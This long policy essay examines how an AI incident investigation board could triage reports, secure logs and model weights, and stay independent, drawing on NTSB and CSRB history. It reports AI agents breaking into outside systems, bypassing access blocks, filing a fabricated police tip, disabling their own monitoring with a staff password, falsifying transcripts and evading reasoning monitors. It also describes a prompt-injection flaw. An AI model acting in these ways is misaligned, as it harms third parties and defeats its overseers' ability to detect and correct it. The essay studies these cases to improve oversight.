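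Having a small number of developers helps because the number of shared faults depends much more on how many models there are than on how many organisations use them. If there were 100,000 deployers instead of 10,000, and shared models still caused 90% of incidents, the same 36 faults would each produce ten times as many reports but would still take 216 staff to investigate. Triage would need 250 people and investigating set-up faults would need 500, so the board would still have to skip most set-up faults or leave them to someone else.

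If there were four times as many developers, with the original 10,000 deployers divided evenly among them, much of this advantage could disappear. Each fault would reach fewer deployers and lead to only 125 reports. If the new firms' models had as many faults as the old ones, all different, there would be 144 shared faults, and investigating them would take 864 people. The increase would be smaller if some firms' models had faults in common, as they might if the firms used the same training methods or built on the same openly released model.

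Because deployers rely on a few developers, many reports can also arrive at once. Suppose a developer updates a popular model on a Monday, and by Friday 3,000 deployers have reported that their agents are ignoring spending limits. At two hours per report, triage would take 6,000 hours. The 25 triage officers have about 800 hours a week between them, and the usual 400 reports a week already use all of it, so they would never catch up. If they recognised the pattern after 50 reports and spent five minutes on each of the others, triage would take less than 350 hours, but they would still have to put off almost half a week's ordinary work.

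Software could do much of the sorting. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic scanned would need almost 15 years. But the software would make mistakes, as the model that read OpenAI's transcripts for METR and Redwood did. Officers would have to check a sample of the software's groupings by hand, especially the reports it had dismissed as repeats.

### Which incidents to choose

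The harm an accident does is a poor guide to how much people can learn from it. The NTSB made no recommendations after the Nevada air-ambulance crash, which killed five people, but it made 19 new ones after the Alaska Airlines door plug accident, which caused eight minor injuries. Two accidents prove little, but OpenAI's agents provide a similar example. They hurt nobody when they left messages for one another in the software store in May, but a full investigation then might have prevented the July breach. A board would still find it hard to defend passing over a death to investigate a refund, because Congress and the public would probably expect it to take the most serious incidents first.

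A board that looked for novelty would have had good reason to investigate those messages. It would choose failures unlike any it had already explained, so it would avoid repeating an investigation only to learn the same thing. But officers would have to judge novelty from short first reports, before anyone knew the cause. They would also tend to pass over familiar faults, including one that kept recurring because a developer had refused to correct it.

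The board could instead choose faults that could affect the most deployers, much as England's health safety investigator looks for problems that many hospitals share. This is the most efficient rule if shared models cause most incidents, since one investigation may explain hundreds of reports. The board would need to ask the developer how many customers use the affected version. However, this rule could miss dangerous faults that affect few deployers. If one hospital has built its own assistant for calculating doses, a fault in its set-up could kill a patient even though no other deployer is exposed to it.

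Random sampling can show a board what it is missing, which the other rules cannot, although most of the chosen reports would be dull. A random sample revealed the gap in OpenAI's evidence to METR and Redwood. A board could draw 100 of its 20,000 reports at random and find out where each fault lay. It could then estimate the proportion caused by shared models to within about ten percentage points, which is easily precise enough to distinguish between the table's two columns. If each report took a tenth of a staff-year, the sample would take ten staff-years.

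The best rule for choosing incidents is probably a mixture. The board could investigate every incident above a published level of harm and choose most of the others by the number of deployers exposed. It could keep some staff free for unfamiliar failures and a small random sample. The random sample would be hard to maintain under the ROOT CAUSE Act, because a majority of the board would have to vote to investigate cases that looked unimportant.

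### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is the share of deployers' incidents caused by faults in shared models. A one-year pilot could measure it. NIST, or another agency with no power to punish the participants, could recruit several hundred deployers of different sizes and ask them to report every incident and near miss. Investigators would trace a random sample of reports to their causes, and developers would help by rerunning the model versions involved. The pilot would also show how many incidents a typical deployer has, how many reports one fault produces and how long an investigation takes.

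Volunteers might be more careful than other deployers, and they could report only the incidents they noticed. Investigators could check for missed incidents by searching some participants' logs, as Anthropic searched its transcripts. If they found nine unreported incidents for every one reported, the 10,000 deployers in the calculation would have 200,000 incidents a year, and the board would receive reports of many more of them if monitoring improved.

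Developers could publish two of the figures without waiting for a pilot: how many organisations use each version of a model, and how many complained about each fault that the developer later corrected.

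## Whether investigators could get the logs and the model weights

Investigators in a pilot could trace incidents to their causes only if they could see what each agent had done. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". In one method it covers, a language model suggests possible causes from the text of a report. To find out which suggestion is right, investigators need records from inside the system, and often no single organisation holds them all.

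### What each record can prove

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of an agent's failure into three classes:

- System factors come from how people built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to users and tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular case, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
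- Cognitive errors are mistakes in what the agent did. It may have overlooked an input, misread it, chosen badly or carried out a sound plan wrongly. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent has a humanlike mind.

Of the three explanations for the retailer's wrong refund, the new model version is a system factor, the old holiday policy is a contextual factor, and the misread date is a cognitive error, though the order system's format made the misreading possible.

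Ezell and colleagues also match each kind of record to the causes it could reveal. Training documents and change logs help identify only system factors, and details of a tool's settings help identify only contextual ones. The agent's written reasoning and its actions can help identify all three kinds of cause.

No single rule sets how long these records must last, so the table gives a rough picture of common practice.

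| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Developer or cloud host; deployer, if it keeps a copy | Often weeks at the developer; the deployer sets its own period | What the user asked and what the agent read and answered |
| Tool calls and results | Deployer or agent vendor; any outside site the agent used | Each holder decides | What the agent did and what information came back |
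| Written reasoning | Developer; sometimes the deployer | As long as the outputs, if anyone stores it | The grounds the agent stated for acting |
| System instructions | Whoever wrote them: deployer, vendor or developer | Until someone overwrites them, unless old versions survive | What the agent had orders to do or avoid |
| Permissions | Deployer or vendor; developer in its own tests | Current settings only, unless someone logs changes | What the agent could do without a person's approval |
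| Model version | Developer or cloud host; its name may be in the deployer's logs | Until the developer withdraws and deletes it | Which other deployers might have the same fault |
| Training and evaluation records | Developer | Developer decides | Whether training rewarded the behaviour and whether tests gave a warning |
| Weights | Developer or cloud host; anyone, if released | Developer decides | Whether the behaviour recurs when conditions change |

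Users may hold evidence too. If an agent works in a customer's browser, the customer may be the only one who knows which accounts were open or which permissions she had granted in an earlier session.

Outsiders can establish little about an incident without the logs and the model weights. In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An attacker could make Copilot disclose confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders could not judge whether the fix addressed the cause.

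Investigators can sometimes learn a good deal from a few lines of instructions. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude Haiku 4.5, the Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. An investigator with those instructions could recommend adding that prohibition, but would still not know why the model had posed as a witness.

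The training records may show why an incident happened. Anthropic partly blames reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for completing a task, for a group of incidents that includes the false tip. Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* explains that if training wrongly rewards a way around an obstacle, the model may use the same method elsewhere. Only someone with the training records could check whether that had happened.

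Even a developer with every record may not find the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The company had made several changes that each looked beneficial, and could say only that in combination they "may have played a part". More documents would not have helped an outside investigator find the cause.

### What the weights add

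Logs record what happened in one run. With the weights, an investigator can restart the model partway through that run, change one thing, and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this after its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. The experiments showed differences between cases that looked similar in the logs.

Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out that its target was a real company. But the company had the same name as the fictional target, so the model assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented the breach.

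That remedy looks weaker for Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behavior changed little. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

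Reruns can also show that an incident ended early only by luck. An unreleased Anthropic research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. A board that had only the log might have concluded that a safeguard had worked and closed the case.

With the weights, investigators can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can sometimes identify patterns in activations that correspond to a concept, such as whether a situation is real. Anthropic found weak signs that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This method is promising but too uncertain to settle a dispute about what caused an incident.

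Investigators can do many reruns without having the weights. The retailer could test its date format through the developer's interface, as long as the old version of the model was still available there. Studying activations requires deeper access, and on most commercial services, so does restarting a model partway through its reasoning.

### Where reruns and written reasoning mislead

Rerunning a model on the same input can produce different outputs because the model normally chooses each word or word fragment at random from weighted options. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the settings that control this randomness, along with the exact model version. Without the settings, an investigator can still estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but measuring rare behaviour takes many reruns.

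If an agent makes a dangerous choice once in every 1,000 runs, an investigator who reruns it 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing that choice, and needs about 3,000 reruns to reduce that chance to 5%. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so 3,000 complete reruns would use at least 30,000 hours of model time. Restarting the model shortly before the choice would take far less time, but the investigator would have to know which moment mattered.

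The websites an agent used can also change after an incident. After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the minister responsible asked for its data to move to a newer government site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Even if the portal had stayed the same, an investigator could not responsibly rerun the agent on it, since a faithful rerun would repeat the break-in. The investigator would need a replica that returns the original site's responses, which is possible only if somebody recorded them.

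Recreating an incident in a simulation introduces new uncertainty. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested two newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, the test could not show what they would do on the real internet.

A model's written reasoning is easier to obtain than a rerun and more tempting to rely on. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed the breaches mainly to operational failures because the models had regularly written that the internet was a simulation. After the reruns, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It conceded that it should not have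 made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on its statements.

In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results the model had received, one at a time and without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely than the original model had been to read the results as coming from a real system. The evidence was clear enough in isolation, so something about the long task had biased how the model interpreted it.

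Training can make written reasoning even less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that when developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it can learn to hide the misbehaviour. Automated monitors can misjudge written reasoning, as human readers can. Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that no real harm was occurring.

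The reasoning still has some value as evidence. It correctly showed that Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company. Like a witness statement, it may be accurate, but investigators would need to support it with tool calls, reruns or other records.

### How long the evidence lasts

In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. It could keep them for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation, or longer if the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers sign agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default. These terms may have changed, but two incidents from 2026 show how easily a 30-day period could run out.

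The Australian portal blocked the OpenAI agent from some information, and the agent got around the block on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI found the activity in a review it began after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the company had a record of the activity by 12 August, 55 days after the bypass. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the bypass.

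The Philadelphia tip took longer to find but less time to report. The model submitted it on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police were told on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) reports that the police objected to the delay.

A third case took longer than either. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August, at least 182 days later.

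The table shows what would have survived if the developer had deleted the logs after a fixed period.

| Logs kept for | Australian portal | Philadelphia tip | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Lost before OpenAI noticed | Lost before Anthropic noticed | Lost before Anthropic noticed |
| 60 days | OpenAI had five days to save them; lost before the government heard | Lost before Anthropic noticed | Lost before Anthropic noticed |
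| 90 days | Six days left when OpenAI told the government | Nine days left when Anthropic told the police | Lost before Anthropic noticed |
| 180 days | Available | Available | Lost before Anthropic noticed |
| One year | Available | Available | Available |

The developers still had logs in all three cases. Their own staff were running the agents, so the terms for customers' data did not apply. If a customer's agent had done the same things, the developer would have deleted its copy each time under the 30-day default. The two-year exception would not have helped, because it applies only if the developer detects a violation within the first 30 days.

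Short retention can also prevent anyone from discovering an incident. Anthropic found its first three breaches by searching 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set that included the January case. Staff noticed the set while assembling material for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. The January breach would have remained unknown if the company had deleted its test logs after six months.

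Keeping every conversation for a year would help investigators, but it would pose a serious risk to users' privacy. People ask AI models about illnesses, debts and divorces, and the more of those conversations a developer stores, the more damage a theft would do. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that can do more harm, such as those that make purchases or help with financial decisions. A developer could also keep tool calls for a year and delete most of the surrounding conversation sooner. Investigators could then see what the agent had done, though they might not know why.

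Logs are harder to get when a customer wants the developer to store nothing. A hospital may have a good privacy reason for such an agreement but also run an agent whose mistakes could injure someone. In return, the developer could require the hospital to keep its own secure logs. Otherwise, an investigator might have no record of what the agent read before it gave a wrong dose.

The affected organisation has some evidence that the developer does not control. Anderson reports in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* that once the police knew about the tip, they found it in the website's records and confirmed that a spam filter had stopped it. They could use their copy to show what had arrived, but not to identify the model or explain its behaviour. In Australia, investigators also want to know why the government's own systems failed to detect the intrusion,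 according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### When no rule requires recording

The NTSB has investigated automated systems whose maker could decide what to record. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. The two crashes killed three people in total. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road.

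Federal rules specify what a car's event data recorder must capture if it has one, but they do not cover data on automated driving. Ford recorded some of that data voluntarily, and the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows that the results were uneven. In the San Antonio case, one set of data the car transmitted ended about five and a half minutes before the impact. The Philadelphia car supplied images of the road at one-second intervals, from two seconds before the crash to three seconds after it.

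Ford also learned of the crashes late. Its staff learned of the first from an online forum post nearly two weeks afterwards. They heard about the second a month after it happened, when the NTSB contacted them because the police had been unable to get information about the system. The data Ford's cars transmitted did not include whether an airbag had gone off.

These gaps distort the official count of such crashes. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation, about 85% of the national total, while most other manufacturers each reported fewer than 32. Tesla learned of most of its cases from data its cars transmitted. The NTSB thought the difference was too large for the cars' performance alone to explain. Similarly, an AI developer that monitored its agents closely could look more dangerous than one that did not.

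The investigators nevertheless established probable causes. They had a driver in a similar car hold up a phone in line with the road. Ford's camera system could not distinguish looking at the phone from watching the traffic, so the driver in Philadelphia could have used her phone without an alert. This test resembles rerunning an AI model with one condition changed. It was possible because a similar car was easy to find, whereas an AI developer may have withdrawn the version that caused an incident.

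The NTSB called for mandatory crash data recording and automatic crash notification. Ford said it would consider the recommendations seriously and emphasised that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to Skores's *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*.

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, roboticists Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) propose building an "ethical black box" into robots. It would continuously store what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its motors and its software's main decisions. They work through a fictional case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home and her care robot does not call for help.

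The recorder in their example shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to sensors around the flat, and that the robot's own sensors produced faulty data. A cleaner tells investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which probably caused the faulty data. Even an excellent log would not have recorded the cleaning. The team concludes that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. Its recommendations include a backup connection and cleaning without disinfectant.

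A recorder for AI agents would need a much longer memory than the aircraft and car recorders that inspired it. Aircraft recorders typically keep the latest 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may keep only 30 seconds, because people notice a crash right away. In contrast, nobody noticed the Philadelphia tip for 72 days. The recorder would also have to prevent the agent from altering its records, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts.

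*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard that covers near misses as well as accidents and allows the recorder to be software. Even with a common format, developers of AI agents would still have to decide which data to record, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already listed these as open questions.

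### Four levels of access

A legal power to obtain evidence, such as the subpoenas in Markey's bill or the European Commission's power to demand documents and evaluate models, does not determine how investigators should handle the evidence. They could work at any of four levels, each giving them more freedom than the last but exposing the developer to more risk.

At the lowest level of access, the developer answers written questions. It keeps the weights and can remove trade secrets and users' names before replying. This may be enough to learn which model version a retailer was using, but it is a poor way to investigate a disputed cause, because a company can be honestly mistaken, as Anthropic was in July, and outsiders couldn't find out.

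Under supervised queries, investigators would design their own tests and either have the developer's staff run them or send them through a restricted interface. Ezell and colleagues suggest interfaces that expose parts of a model's internal workings, with technical support from the developer. Investigators could search logs the same way and see names only where they were relevant. The risk of theft is low if the interface limits what anyone can extract. The main drawback is that the developer can see each query and work out what the investigators suspect.

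Investigators could run more open-ended experiments on a preserved model at the developer's premises. They would use isolated computers with the same model version, scaffolding and settings as in the incident. They would see trade secrets, so they would need to accept confidentiality rules and probably a temporary ban on working for competitors. METR and Redwood Research read logs at OpenAI but could not run the main model, which the company had encrypted after the attack. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but the developer should be able to unlock it for an investigation under controls agreed in advance.

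Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the reviewers eight weeks, with a possible extension, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also lets employees share confidential information with them. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI first offered in July, though they still depend on Anthropic's consent.

A board with its own copy of the weights could run the model in its own laboratory without the developer watching. It would also need powerful computers, the model's scaffolding and replicas of its tools. Anyone who stole the copy could use the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not recall it. A board the size of the CSB would struggle to protect the copy from foreign intelligence services that might want to steal it. A transfer seems justified only if the developer is obstructing the investigation or going out of business, and even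 then a secure government laboratory would be a better place for the copy than the board's offices.

Supervised queries would probably be enough for most deployers' incidents, since investigators usually need to find out whether the wrong action recurs when one input changes. On-site work makes more sense for serious incidents in which the agent's reasoning may be misleading. At every level of access, investigators would see private information about people not involved in the incident. They could read complete logs under strict controls and publish redacted ones, as Ezell and colleagues propose.

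Victims may also want secrecy. Anthropic did not name the outside organisations in its October report because some of them asked it not to, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A board could usually withhold the names and still describe the weakness that the agent exploited.

Testing a model is much easier when its weights have been released, because anyone with suitable computers can run the same version. If the deployer had retrained the model, investigators would also need the deployer's copy. But there are no central logs, so if the deployer kept no records, investigators could test the model thoroughly and still not learn what had happened.

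### What a trial would need to show

Investigators could test these arrangements before a serious incident occurs. Winfield and colleagues' robot project planned staged accidents in which volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators. A similar trial for AI agents could use faults whose causes the organisers already know. The organisers could leave an old policy in one deployer's folder, give a second deployer an ambiguous date format, and train the model behind a third deployer's agent to trust any customer who mentions a manager.

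Separate teams would investigate the same incidents with different levels of access. The organisers would measure how often each team found the true cause, how long that took, and how often the team confidently named a wrong cause. Some incidents should be at least 80 days old when the teams first hear of them, as the Australian and Philadelphia cases were. This would show which records real companies still have. A security team should try to steal the model during the on-site work, and a privacy specialist should count how many unrelated users' conversations the investigators opened.

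The comparison between supervised queries and on-site work would matter most for designing a board. If both found the planted causes about equally often, the board could reserve on-site work for exceptional cases. If only the on-site teams could detect the fault in the third agent's training, Congress would have to give the board the power to enter developers' premises and use their computers, as well as to demand documents.

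## Whether investigators would be independent, and whether blame should be kept out

Even if a board could enter a developer's premises, it would need people who could understand what it found there, and most such people work for developers or used to. They may protect those companies, as a manufacturer's engineers may when they help the NTSB under its party system. But a board that avoided everyone with ties to the industry might not understand the evidence.

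Investigators want engineers to admit mistakes, but people harmed by an accident want to use those admissions in court. A company therefore has more reason to influence an investigation when the report could help someone sue it.

### Boeing and TWA Flight 800

In July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Boeing joined the NTSB's investigation as a party and assigned technical experts to it full-time. According to GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from Congress's investigative agency to Senator Chuck Grassley, the NTSB asked Boeing to search its records for anything about heat in the centre fuel tank, and Boeing's commercial aircraft division replied that it had no test data. But in 1980, Boeing's military division had studied overheating in the same tank of the E-4B, the military version of the 747.

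A librarian at a Boeing site in Oklahoma found the study during a clear-out in December 1997. Boeing gave it to the Air Force, which had paid for it. NTSB officials first heard of it at an Air Force meeting in March 1999 and asked for a copy, but received only a summary. They got the full study that June, nearly three years after the crash, and only because Grassley's subcommittee intervened.

The evidence that anybody at Boeing meant to hide the study is weak, although critics said that the company had withheld it. Staff in the commercial division admitted that they should have found the study in 1996, and blamed human error for an incomplete search. Officials in both divisions told GAO that, to their knowledge, nobody had held it back on purpose. Grassley said the inquiry found "no evidence of a conspiracy", in a statement that Boeing (1999) quoted in a press release. The inquiry lasted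 two months and relied heavily on interviews with the organisations involved, so it could have missed something.

NTSB leaders said the study would have saved them time and money. According to CBS News' *Flight 800 Paper Trail*, investigators believed it could have led them straight to the fuel tanks and spared them months of looking for signs of a bomb or missile. But the NTSB issued recommendations about heat in the tanks in December 1996, five months after the crash, without having seen the study. It might have been more useful in 1990, when the centre tank of a Boeing 737 exploded in Manila. NTSB leaders thought it might have led to earlier recommendations.

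Under the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which everyone working for a party must sign, a party that withholds relevant information can lose its place in the investigation. That threat does little to prevent a careless search, because the company doesn't know what it has missed. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts in 2026 was incomplete and missed its January breach. An AI board should therefore run its own searches and check them against random samples, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

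### What RAND recommended

The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned RAND, a research institute, to review the agency. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could compromise an investigation or appear to do so. They also thought poor training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations.

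Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reports some of RAND's early findings. NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, compared with an industry average of 42, and 40% of the most experienced said they were getting no training. Investigators in that position would find it hard to notice when a manufacturer's engineer had left something out. Kahl's *The Book Shelf* (2001), a review for a group of air-disaster families, makes the same point that investigators have to know which questions to ask and whether they are getting the right answers.

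Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had overseen the NTSB, told Salon that the conflicts of interest balance out because each party wants to avoid blame and so has to persuade the others. Hall pointed to Boeing, which found in its own tests that the 737's rudder could jam. Boeing told the NTSB, and the redesign and repairs cost well over $100 million.

The same aircraft also provides evidence against the system. While the NTSB was investigating a 1991 crash that killed 25 people, Boeing and United Airlines found another 737 with rudder problems and tested it before telling the agency, which publicly criticised them. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator in private practice, said he had encountered delays, shading of the truth and misleading statements from parties "all the time". So companies sometimes disclose expensive faults, but may do so later than investigators would like.

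RAND wanted experts from government laboratories and universities to become full participants in investigations. Elias (2006), in *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*, found that the NTSB had signed an agreement with NASA and worked closely with several military laboratories, but that NASA and the laboratories still played only a supporting role. Under its guidance to parties, the NTSB generally keeps outside consultants off its investigative groups because it wants people who know the particular product or operation.

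Companies can also try to influence the Board's members, who vote on the cause. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001 after its tail fin came off. The Board's former chairman, Ellen Engleman Conners, said the airline and Airbus, which made the plane, had put intense pressure on members over the wording of the final report. She maintained lobbying had delayed investigations but had not changed an outcome.

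However, the members split over the order of the causes. The majority emphasized the design of the rudder controls more than the staff had recommended, and the airline's pilot training less. Two members objected that this played down the training's effect on what the pilot did. There was a reasonable case for the change, since the new order matched the new recommendations more closely. Elias warns that the public might suspect lobbying caused the change, but does not show that it did. An AI board could reduce such suspicion by publishing its staff's draft findings, its members' changes and a record of their meetings with companies.

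### When the developer is the only party

Mineta's argument is strongest when a case has several parties with opposing interests. After the collision over the Potomac River in January 2025, the parties to the NTSB's investigation included the airline, the Army, the FAA, the manufacturers, and associations representing pilots and air traffic controllers, according to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. If the Army's experts had blamed the airline unfairly, the airline's experts could have objected.

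In the Hugging Face case, a board could have named OpenAI, Hugging Face and the maker of the software store that the agents misused as parties. Hugging Face had good reason to challenge OpenAI's account of the attack, but it did not know how OpenAI had trained its models. The case of the laboratory agent that used a staff password to switch off its monitoring is harder, because it affected nobody outside the company and so the developer would be the only party.

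Researchers at a rival laboratory would know enough to challenge the developer, but they would have a commercial interest in a damning report and could learn trade secrets. A board could ask them to propose tests and comment on anonymised results without showing them the weights or the training records. The developer's own employees could provide another check. They have no equivalent of a pilots' union to represent them in an investigation, so the board would have to let engineers speak to it without their managers in the room.

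Staff exchanges would give a board current skills, but someone on loan from a developer expects to go back. Former employees may still hold shares in the company or have friends there, and some have a grievance. Banning both groups would leave very few candidates. It would be more practical to keep a permanent core of technical staff who can't return to a developer for a fixed period, and to use people on loan only in cases that don't involve their employer or its close competitors.

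Funding can also make reviewers dependent. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied on its permission and on free use of its models. AI companies have so far chosen who investigates them, whereas in aviation the investigator decides which companies take part. The NTSB calls its decision on this "final and not appealable".

Senator Josh Hawley, who opened his own inquiry in September, complained that the reviewers could not question the main model behind the attack and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Yet the reviewers published findings that contradicted OpenAI's account of the motive, and Anthropic later agreed to give METR much broader access. This is some evidence that reviewers can publish a critical report and still get work from developers. Stronger evidence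 would be a developer inviting the same reviewers back after they had blamed its senior managers.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) is the nearest thing to an NTSB that the United States has had for digital systems. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and DHS launched it in February 2022 with 15 members. Robert Silvers, a senior DHS official, chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. The other members came from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA, companies including Microsoft and Verizon, and nonprofits. They served part-time and kept their other jobs.

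The CSRB could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate. DHS asked Congress for a limited subpoena power in 2023, but Congress did not pass the bill. The board's first report, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software used in thousands of products. Its second, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers.

Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into federal agencies through a software update, but the board never reviewed it. The hackers had also exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product, and a Microsoft employee sat on the original board. Nothing shows that the employee's presence affected the decision not to review the hack, but the question would not arise if no board members had industry jobs.

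The board's third report did a lot to answer doubts about its independence. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. In September, Microsoft said the hackers had probably taken the key from a file left after a software crash. In November, it told the board that this account was inaccurate, but it did not publish a correction until March 2024, after the board had questioned it repeatedly.

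The CSRB published its findings in April 2024, less than eight months after DHS announced the review. It called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also said Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

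The CSRB's review of Microsoft is the best evidence that a board with industry members can criticise a powerful company. The board took some care over conflicts of interest. Dmitri Alperovitch replaced Adkins, whose employer competes with Microsoft, as deputy chair for the review. Alperovitch had co-founded CrowdStrike, another competitor, but had left it several years earlier. Few people were qualified even in cybersecurity, an older and larger field than frontier AI.

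The review is weaker evidence that a board can do without subpoenas. Microsoft cooperated, but it sells a great deal of software to the federal government, and refusing would have put those sales at risk. A developer that had fewer government customers, or that feared prosecution, might answer only the easy questions.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and that review stopped. Because the CSRB existed under an executive order and the department's authority, the department could dismiss all its members in a day. Either of the autumn bills would at least establish a new board by statute, though the ROOT CAUSE Act would put it inside the same department.

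### Removals and vacancies at the NTSB

Being set up by law has not fully protected the NTSB either. Under its statute, a president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025, Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, without publicly giving any of those reasons, and Brown sued. Congress could copy the same protection into a law on AI investigations, but it would do little to protect investigators if the courts would not enforce it against a president.

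Some members leave by choice. Michael Graham, a later vice chairman, announced in August that he would retire on 2 October 2026 (NTSB 2026). By November, two of the five seats were vacant. A president can also weaken a board by leaving seats empty, as Trump has done at the CSB. An AI board could let members stay until their successors arrive, as the NTSB does, but this doesn't help when a member retires or a president dismisses one.

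Removing an investigator can do damage even if it changes no finding, because investigators must also look independent, as the Senate committee held in 1974. Members of an AI board might soften the wording of a report on a favoured company, or on a federal agency's own AI agent, without being asked, if they expected to lose their jobs over it.

### The case for keeping blame out

Independence helps investigators report what they find, but they also need people to give them information. Hoefer notes that a more candid incident report may be more useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

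American aviation law deals with this partly by barring the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. The NTSB's rules apply this bar to the Board's own final report, which states the probable cause, but allow lawyers to use the factual reports that its investigators write. NTSB employees may testify about the facts but may not give opinions on the cause.

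The Board's conclusion stays public, but a family that sues has to prove the cause again with its own experts, using the facts in the docket. This lets the Board name the most likely cause without following a court's rules on evidence. Cynthia Lebow, who led the RAND study, told Salon that the probable cause would be too prejudicial to put before a jury. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for families of Flight 800 victims and a critic of the party system, agreed with her on that.

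The rule does much less to protect what people say. Litigants may eventually use factual information from an NTSB investigation, and the NTSB requires parties to waive any claim of legal privilege over information they receive by taking part. Interview records often end up in the public docket. The NTSB's rule would therefore do little to reassure an engineer at an AI developer who was worried about what she told investigators.

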